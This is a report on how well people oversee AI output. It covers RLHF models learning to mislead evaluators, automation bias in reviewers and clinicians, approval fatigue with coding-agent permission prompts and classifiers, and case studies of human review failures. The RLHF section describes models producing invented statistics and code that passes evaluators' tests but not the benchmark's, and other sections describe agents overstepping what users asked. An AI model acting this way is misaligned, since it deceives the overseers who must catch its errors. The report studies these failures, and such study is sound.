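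Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Fifty contain an obvious mistake, and reviewers approve 20% of these. The other fifty contain a subtle mistake, and reviewers approve 70% of these. Reviewers therefore approve 45 wrong answers. If training changes the mix to 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones, they approve 65, even though the model gives as many wrong answers as before and the reviewers are just as careful.

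Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used two small models, Llama 2 for reading questions and DeepSeek Coder for programming problems. People checked each model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. They saw a question, two possible answers, the model's choice and its argument for it, and the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Nobody could read a passage that long closely in three minutes, so evaluators probably relied on the argument to find the relevant parts. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

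The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of answers to similar questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots.

| | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, after RLHF |
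|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, relative increases of between 50% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated these shares only from questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a different set of questions. In the worst case, evaluators were mistaken 58.5% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

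The models were barely more correct after training, yet evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points. A developer who tracked only approval would have concluded that the training had worked.

Evaluators missed more errors after RLHF even though they tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training, and on the programming problems they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the training, so the increase was not caused by a few gullible people.

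Evaluators' comments help explain how the models' wrong answers changed after RLHF. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of invented statistics.

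After RLHF, the programs also became harder to check. Incorrect programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests. The code was also harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

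The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback because Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, to imitate evaluators in a pilot study who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The results of this method matched evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts matched one another.

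When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it gave more correct answers and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that further training does not always make mistakes harder to spot.

The experiment didn't test a longer time limit, so it can't show how many errors evaluators would have caught with more time. Extra time might not have been enough, since Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after about 20 minutes of research. The experiment's models were also far less capable than current ones. A newer model would get more of these questions right, but its remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to find.

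### The cost of objecting

A reviewer who notices a wrong answer may also have to supply the right one. For example, a developer who rejects an agent's change has to explain the fault or write the code themselves, whereas approving it takes one click.

*Bias in the Loop* measured how the extra work of correcting an error affects reviewers. The study recruited 2,784 participants online in the United States, and each checked ten figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw a table from the report and a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Half of the participants could flag a wrong figure with a click, while the other half also had to type the correct one.

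Participants who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures, but they also flagged fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less inclined to flag a figure (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory), without clearly changing how well they could tell right from wrong.

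Some participants may also have discovered, when they had to find the correct figure, that the one they suspected was right. That would explain the drop in false alarms but not the extra misses, which are the more serious mistake in safety review. The researchers suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct those the first group flags.

People were also more likely to catch an error when a careful comparison with the table was enough to reveal it. They caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for what to count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

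The same thing could happen with the reply about the painkiller. If the reply contained a mistyped dose, the reviewer could find the error by checking the leaflet. If it gave the adult dose to a customer who had asked about a child, the dose would match one in the leaflet, and the reviewer would have to notice that it was the wrong one for a child.

The experiment used only ten tables, so the rate for each kind of error depends on very few examples, and one difficult table could account for much of the gap. Participants made the opposite mistake on one table that required specialist knowledge, where only 21% recognised that the figure was correct.

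The researchers offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this did not make them meaningfully more careful. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the participants may already have been doing their best. The result is therefore weak evidence about professionals who could lose their jobs over a miss.

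Early mistakes by the supposed AI system did not make participants more suspicious either. The first three figures were all wrong for half of them and all right for the other half, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. Participants who had overlooked the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

### Attitudes to AI and the AI label

In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who were sceptical of AI reviewed its suggestions more accurately than others, but they also flagged more of the correct figures. The researchers measured attitudes with a survey about AI and automation, which 1,230 of the participants answered a week before the task. The sceptics were still more accurate after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent on the task.

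Sceptics' higher accuracy may depend partly on how common errors were, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic flags 75% of wrong figures and 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast flags 60% and 25%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic judges 71% of figures correctly and the enthusiast 66%. If only one figure in 100 is wrong, the sceptic judges 65% correctly and the enthusiast 75%. The sceptic still catches more errors, but also raises many more false alarms.

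People may also treat the same mistake differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The suggested score was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair score was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair score was 2.

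Each teacher then gave their own score. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI score | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested score too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Suggested score too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

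When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers left a gap 22% larger if they thought the score came from an AI system, after adjustment for differences between teachers (such as subject and county). The raw averages differ by about 14%.

When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

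Teachers also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected. The suggested score was either three points too harsh or three points too lenient, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 points from the fair score in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one. The AI label therefore added a fairly small amount to a larger tendency to stay near the suggested score. Part of the gap from the fair score may reflect teachers' own views about marking, since no group graded the work without a suggested score.

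The reason for the label's effect is unclear. Teachers rated the source of the suggested score, and in a statistical analysis, how able they thought the source was accounted for about 73% of the effect for harsh scores. But on average they rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, which fits poorly with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so they may have been justifying that choice.

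The label had a clear effect on harsh scores among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou warned that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper's claim is more cautious because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the emissions experiment, where people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors.

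The list of right and wrong answers made the fair score easy to work out, so most teachers probably could have fully corrected the suggested score. Real marking is less clear-cut, and Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on either an AI score or their own judgement.

### Physicians who could ignore the advice

Reviewers with professional knowledge and training in AI also accept wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into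 the advice on three of the cases.

Physicians who received faulty AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (range 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given faulty advice also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

If those averages cover all six cases, the loss was probably larger than average on the three with faulty advice. Physicians would have lost about 28 points on each of those if the faulty advice had no effect on the other three. Some physicians also never saw the advice, because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

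The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been alone. If they would have scored 75% alone, good advice added about ten points and faulty advice took away only about two. If they would have scored 85%, faulty advice caused the whole difference between the groups. Other evidence suggests that faulty advice can make clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below its baseline.

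The trial also can't show how much fluent writing contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that confident, well-written text makes people more likely to accept bad advice, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

People can follow bad advice even when it contains no persuasive text. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

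Information about how reliable the advice is may help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which those who saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. They may have checked the doubtful advice more carefully or simply followed the ratings.

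## What happens when one person approves many AI actions in a row?

Reviewers in the experiments described so far knew that their task was to judge. A person supervising a coding agent is trying to get something else done, and the agent keeps interrupting to ask whether it may continue. In the largest experiment on repeated requests like these, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

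### Why most requests are harmless

To fix a bug, a coding agent may search the project, edit a file, run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again. In manual mode, Claude Code can read and search files freely but must ask before it runs a command or changes a file. The type of action triggers the request, whether or not the action looks dangerous, so running a routine test and deleting a shared database produce much the same prompt.

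Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of these approval decisions a day. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, they will meet a dangerous command about once every ten working days. By then they will have approved roughly 1,000 harmless commands, so nearly every careless approval will have turned out fine.

Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command, which is far less informative than a preview of file changes or a written plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

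Many people stop answering the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of those rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent approve its own actions. Studies of how people answer prompts therefore leave out many of the least cautious users.

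### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor before it changed Claude Code's default in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

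Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. This AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

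| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised detection by 0.6 percentage points, but that person would have had to answer every prompt.

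The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. A person who checks whatever a classifier lets through will tend to face the hardest cases.

The testers added little to detection because they caught few of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. A reviewer who caught 80% of them would have raised detection to about 98%.

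### How much of the loss is fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern.

But most of the misses had another cause, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept catching commands at their early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, which would have removed only 4% of the 910 misses. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work. They may also have been concentrating on the coding task, or not have expected anything dangerous.

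The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click than the rest, or may have had different tasks. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, these differences may explain part of the decline.

### What the experiment leaves open

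Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. It also doesn't say how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the dangers already described in the classifier's rules, 89% would overstate how well the classifier does elsewhere. A modest bias couldn't explain a 75-point difference, but the exact figures are less reliable.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. Some may have approved a command that wipes a database because it was less alarming in an environment built for a study. On their own projects, people might read more carefully, or less carefully because they would have more work to finish.

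Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts (their false alarm rate). If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 14%, their d′ was zero, meaning their refusals were unrelated to danger.

Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), does report both rates. In it, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

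The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and about 6% of the necessary ones. Their d′ was about 1.8, probably far better than the testers managed. But their conditions were also much easier, because each prompt described the action in plain language, nearly two in five actions were unrequested, and the run ended after 18 actions. Some of the misses are also debatable. Thirty participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

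For another 44 participants, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for the participants to review. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so removing many of the harmless requests did not make them better at spotting the unrequested ones. However, a run of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone, so this result is little evidence of whether the same approach would help in a long run.

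A third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They blocked unrequested actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than the group that approved everything one at a time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions, but Yan could not test this. The comparison is not fully randomised, because later recruits all joined the group that set rules.

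### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users refuse 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of plans. Anthropic suspects inattention, which probably plays a part, but several other differences between prompts and plans could produce the same gap.

Rejecting a plan is a normal way to steer the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers gave their reasons for stepping in while an agent worked. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before any work starts, while a single command often can't.

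There are also many more prompts than plans. Suppose a task involves one plan and 16 prompts, and a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt. The chance of refusing at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, the same as the chance of refusing the plan. A user could therefore object equally often at both stages, even though the refusal rate per item is 13 times higher for plans.

Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to say this than the others (61% versus 67%).

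Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Heavy users may still be more likely both to hear of problems and to stop reading prompts, and the survey can't show whether developers heard of a problem before or after they began approving actions without close review. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

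*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the most likely to do damage. Anthropic's testers, a different group, missed most such commands. People may believe they slow down for dangerous requests and still fail to notice them.

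An experiment could separate inattention from the other explanations by showing some users a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a single command. Even if people caught it more often in the plan, they would still need some check on the commands, because an agent may depart from an approved plan.

### Real cases and high-stakes work

The classifier also misses dangerous actions, probably more often than the experiment suggests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%, and that range doesn't account for dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

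The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. A fast filter first flags anything doubtful, and a slower step then reconsiders those actions. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real cases that should have been blocked, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to interrupt people far less often.

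In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An attentive user is well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what they meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Yan, it missed some actions that went too far.

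Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each one. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same gap would also appear, with no difference in harm, if the safety systems flagged 2.6 times as many sessions in auto mode and the extra ones were harmless.

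According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every subscription plan by November 2026. But Anthropic told users in March that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises them to check such changes themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment if people do much better when they stop to examine one important change than when they answer their fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test careful review.

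The day after Anthropic published the results, software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He also pointed out that the classifier had let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Does approving wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approval results from how companies design agents. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct, safe and likely to cause trouble later. The information needed for that judgement is scattered across the agent's reasoning, its plans and the tools it uses, and appears faster than anyone can read it. Under this load, people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

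Mitchell and colleagues then make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Lisanne Bainbridge's point about automation, arguing that people who leave the work to an agent lose touch with the state of the project and, over time, lose the skill needed to notice when something is wrong. Removing one tiring session would not restore that skill.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught few dangerous commands, and fewer as the prompts accumulated, which supports the argument about attention. The experiment doesn't test the loss of skill, which would happen over months. Mitchell and colleagues base that part of their argument on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts, and early evidence such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. A direct test would put dangerous commands in the same users'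 queues in their first month with an agent and again six months later.

Wu and colleagues cite some contrary evidence. In records from millions of Claude Code sessions, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned to ignore routine requests and step in when it matters. But if their reasons were similar to those in the survey, many of the interruptions were meant to correct the agent's direction, not to prevent harm.

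Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt.

They also doubt that better explanations and activity logs would be enough, because a tired user may not read them and the explanations can be wrong. Yan's participants all had clear descriptions, yet even the best-performing group, which approved every action one at a time, allowed 40% of the unrequested actions. Passi and Singh (2026) make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, approval prompts protect people only if they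 can recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to protect reviewers' attention. An agent could ask only about decisions that need human judgement, or finish a set of related changes and present them together. Employers could require breaks, divide long shifts and have someone who doesn't benefit from the work approve it. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. These proposals draw on research in other fields, and the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

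An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a tool that asked people for approval less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, it sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and referred anything sensitive to a person. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the model refers every dangerous one. The person then answers a tenth as many requests, and one in 100 of them is dangerous. That is a large improvement, but volunteers in the visual search experiments still missed 30% of their targets at that prevalence.

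## What do investigations of real failures show?

Investigators start with an error that has already done harm and try to work out why nobody stopped it, whereas experimenters plant an error and count how many people miss it. Investigators can study pressures that no experiment could impose, such as the pressure on a ship's captain who believes a plane is about to attack. But each investigation covers a single failure, and the investigators know from the start how it ended.

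### Working backwards from a failure

Investigators usually build one timeline from logs and recordings, which show what information reached the reviewer and when, and from interviews, which show what the reviewer thought was happening. If a warning was on the screen but the reviewer remembers there being none, the investigators look for a reason, such as haste, tiredness or expectation.

Logs and memories are both imperfect evidence. A log can show that a warning appeared, but rarely that anyone read it. People's memories can change once they learn the outcome, and hindsight bias makes the outcome seem easier to have foreseen than it was. Investigators are prone to this bias too, because they already know which of the many signals mattered.

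Studying only failures also makes it hard to judge whether haste caused them. Suppose two companies each review 200 releases, and ten go wrong at each. At both companies, investigators find that reviewers were in a hurry in eight of the ten cases.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried reviews | 160 | 40 |
| Failures among hurried reviews | 8 (5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Unhurried reviews | 40 | 160 |
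| Failures among unhurried reviews | 2 (5%) | 2 (about 1%) |

Hurried reviews fail no more often than others at company A, but 16 times as often at company B. Investigators can't tell the companies apart by examining only the ten failures. They need something to compare against, such as another reviewer's judgment of the same evidence, or notes the original reviewer made before forming an expectation.

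### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Although this was combat, the task was similar to a routine safety review because the captain's officers had to check an identification before he acted on it, and he could have decided not to fire.

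Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. A naval laboratory that analysed the tapes said their quality was as good as any its analysts had worked with.

| | The ship's report after the shootdown | The ship's tapes at missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
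| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the type that airliners use |

About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the order to fire. Fogarty calculated that the captain had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide. Throughout, the captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the room.

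The wrong identification probably began with a technical error. A crew member selected the plane on his console as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. But the device that read identification signals stayed set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew member announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the plane on a large display.

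The crew had reasons to believe the label. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. American ships in the Gulf had made 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. But crews challenge only planes that worry them, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's air traffic centres in a single week that July.

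Later evidence did little to change the crew's view. A crew member checked the identification signal again and received only the type that airliners send, though military planes can send it too. An officer jumped up and said the plane might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The plane did not answer the ship's warnings, and the captain took this as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with take-off, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. If so, an airliner was about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, so the silence was weak evidence either way.

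### The reports of a descending plane

In the last minute before the captain fired, the crew member who relayed information about aircraft said the plane was descending, and he reportedly ended up yelling. His console would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

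This explanation is plausible, but the specialists reached it largely by ruling out a correct reading of the console, and they arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Fogarty gives a simpler alternative, that the crew member called out the plane's distance and others took it for altitude, or that he confused the two numbers himself. The crew member remembered an altitude of 11,000 feet until the plane was 11 miles away, and 10,000 feet at ten miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. Mistaking miles of distance for thousands of feet would produce this pattern. If this is what happened, expectation explains only why nobody noticed the mistake.

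Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea. The crew member had seen a real number but remembered seeing it earlier. An investigator with only the testimony would have had several witnesses who wrongly agreed that the plane was descending before it was hit.

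The crew of USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, was the closest thing to a comparison group. Two of its members remembered identifying the plane as a flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain remembered deciding that it was no threat. But the plane was not heading for the Sides, so the ship's crew had less to fear. They also testified after learning that the plane was an airliner, so hindsight may have affected their memories too.

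A little extra time did not correct the mistake. The captain had planned to fire when the plane was 20 miles away but held off for one to two minutes. The plane kept climbing during that time, but the reports he heard changed from climbing to descending. He might have discovered the error if he had spent the extra time on the air threat, but he was still occupied with the gunboats. The large display he used also did not show the plane's altitude.

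### Disputes about the Vincennes

Officials disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent affected the outcome. Crist thought they may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified plane that was heading for his ship and not answering. If Crowe was right, the crew distorted the evidence, but this probably did not cause the shootdown. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

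The tapes can't settle this dispute because the system did not save what the captain and his senior officers did at their own consoles. The captain testified that the descent was only one of many pieces of information.

Crist also issued a letter of censure to the adviser who had not checked the altitude. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the defence secretary did so.

The ship's position is also disputed. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an association that records the history of American diplomacy, places the incident in Iranian territorial waters. The crew had said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters. Fogarty was also not fully independent, because he worked for Crist, whose command was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. He also lacked evidence that Iran could best have supplied, such as the plane's flight recorder.

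Even so, the investigation corrected the first official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had stayed inside the corridor and climbed steadily.

### The fingerprint that was not Brandon Mayfield's

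In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for 14 days. Dror and colleagues later used the mistaken match to mislead fingerprint examiners in their experiment.

The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), interviewed about 70 people and hired three outside fingerprint experts. It reported its findings in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*.

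An FBI examiner marked seven features of the Madrid print, such as places where a ridge ended or split. A computer then searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates, including Mayfield's. After comparing Mayfield's print with the Madrid print in detail, the examiner charted 15 features that they seemed to share.

The Madrid print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Ten of the 15 features also matched Daoud's finger, an extremely unusual coincidence. The other five were not on his finger. The DOJ OIG concluded that the examiner had seen them in blurred parts of the Madrid print because he had already seen them in Mayfield's, and called this circular reasoning.

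The investigators could identify the five false features because they knew the true source of the print. That knowledge also exposed them to hindsight bias, because the experts who judged those parts of the print too blurred to use already knew the features were false. The seven features the examiner marked before he saw Mayfield's print are better evidence, and they include none of the five false ones. But they also leave out at least three of the ten genuine features, so they don't prove that he invented the false ones later. A complete list of features made before the comparison would have been much stronger evidence.

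The examiners also explained away differences between the prints. Under FBI rules, a single difference rules out a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger, so the examiners decided that it came from a separate touch. But the ridges lined up across the gap, and the pressure looked the same on both sides.

According to the DOJ OIG, each explanation was plausible on its own, but together they required too many rationalisations. If an examiner relies on five independent explanations, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, far below the 100% certainty that the FBI claimed for a match.

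### Why three more checks failed

A second FBI examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. In May, a court-appointed expert also agreed. The day he reported his conclusion, Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's.

The FBI had already asked seven fingerprint experts from several organisations to review the error. They concluded that knowing the first examiner's answer had "tainted" the later checks within the FBI. The DOJ OIG did not find compelling evidence of this. It pointed out that the court's expert made the same mistake, even though he had no FBI colleague to contradict.

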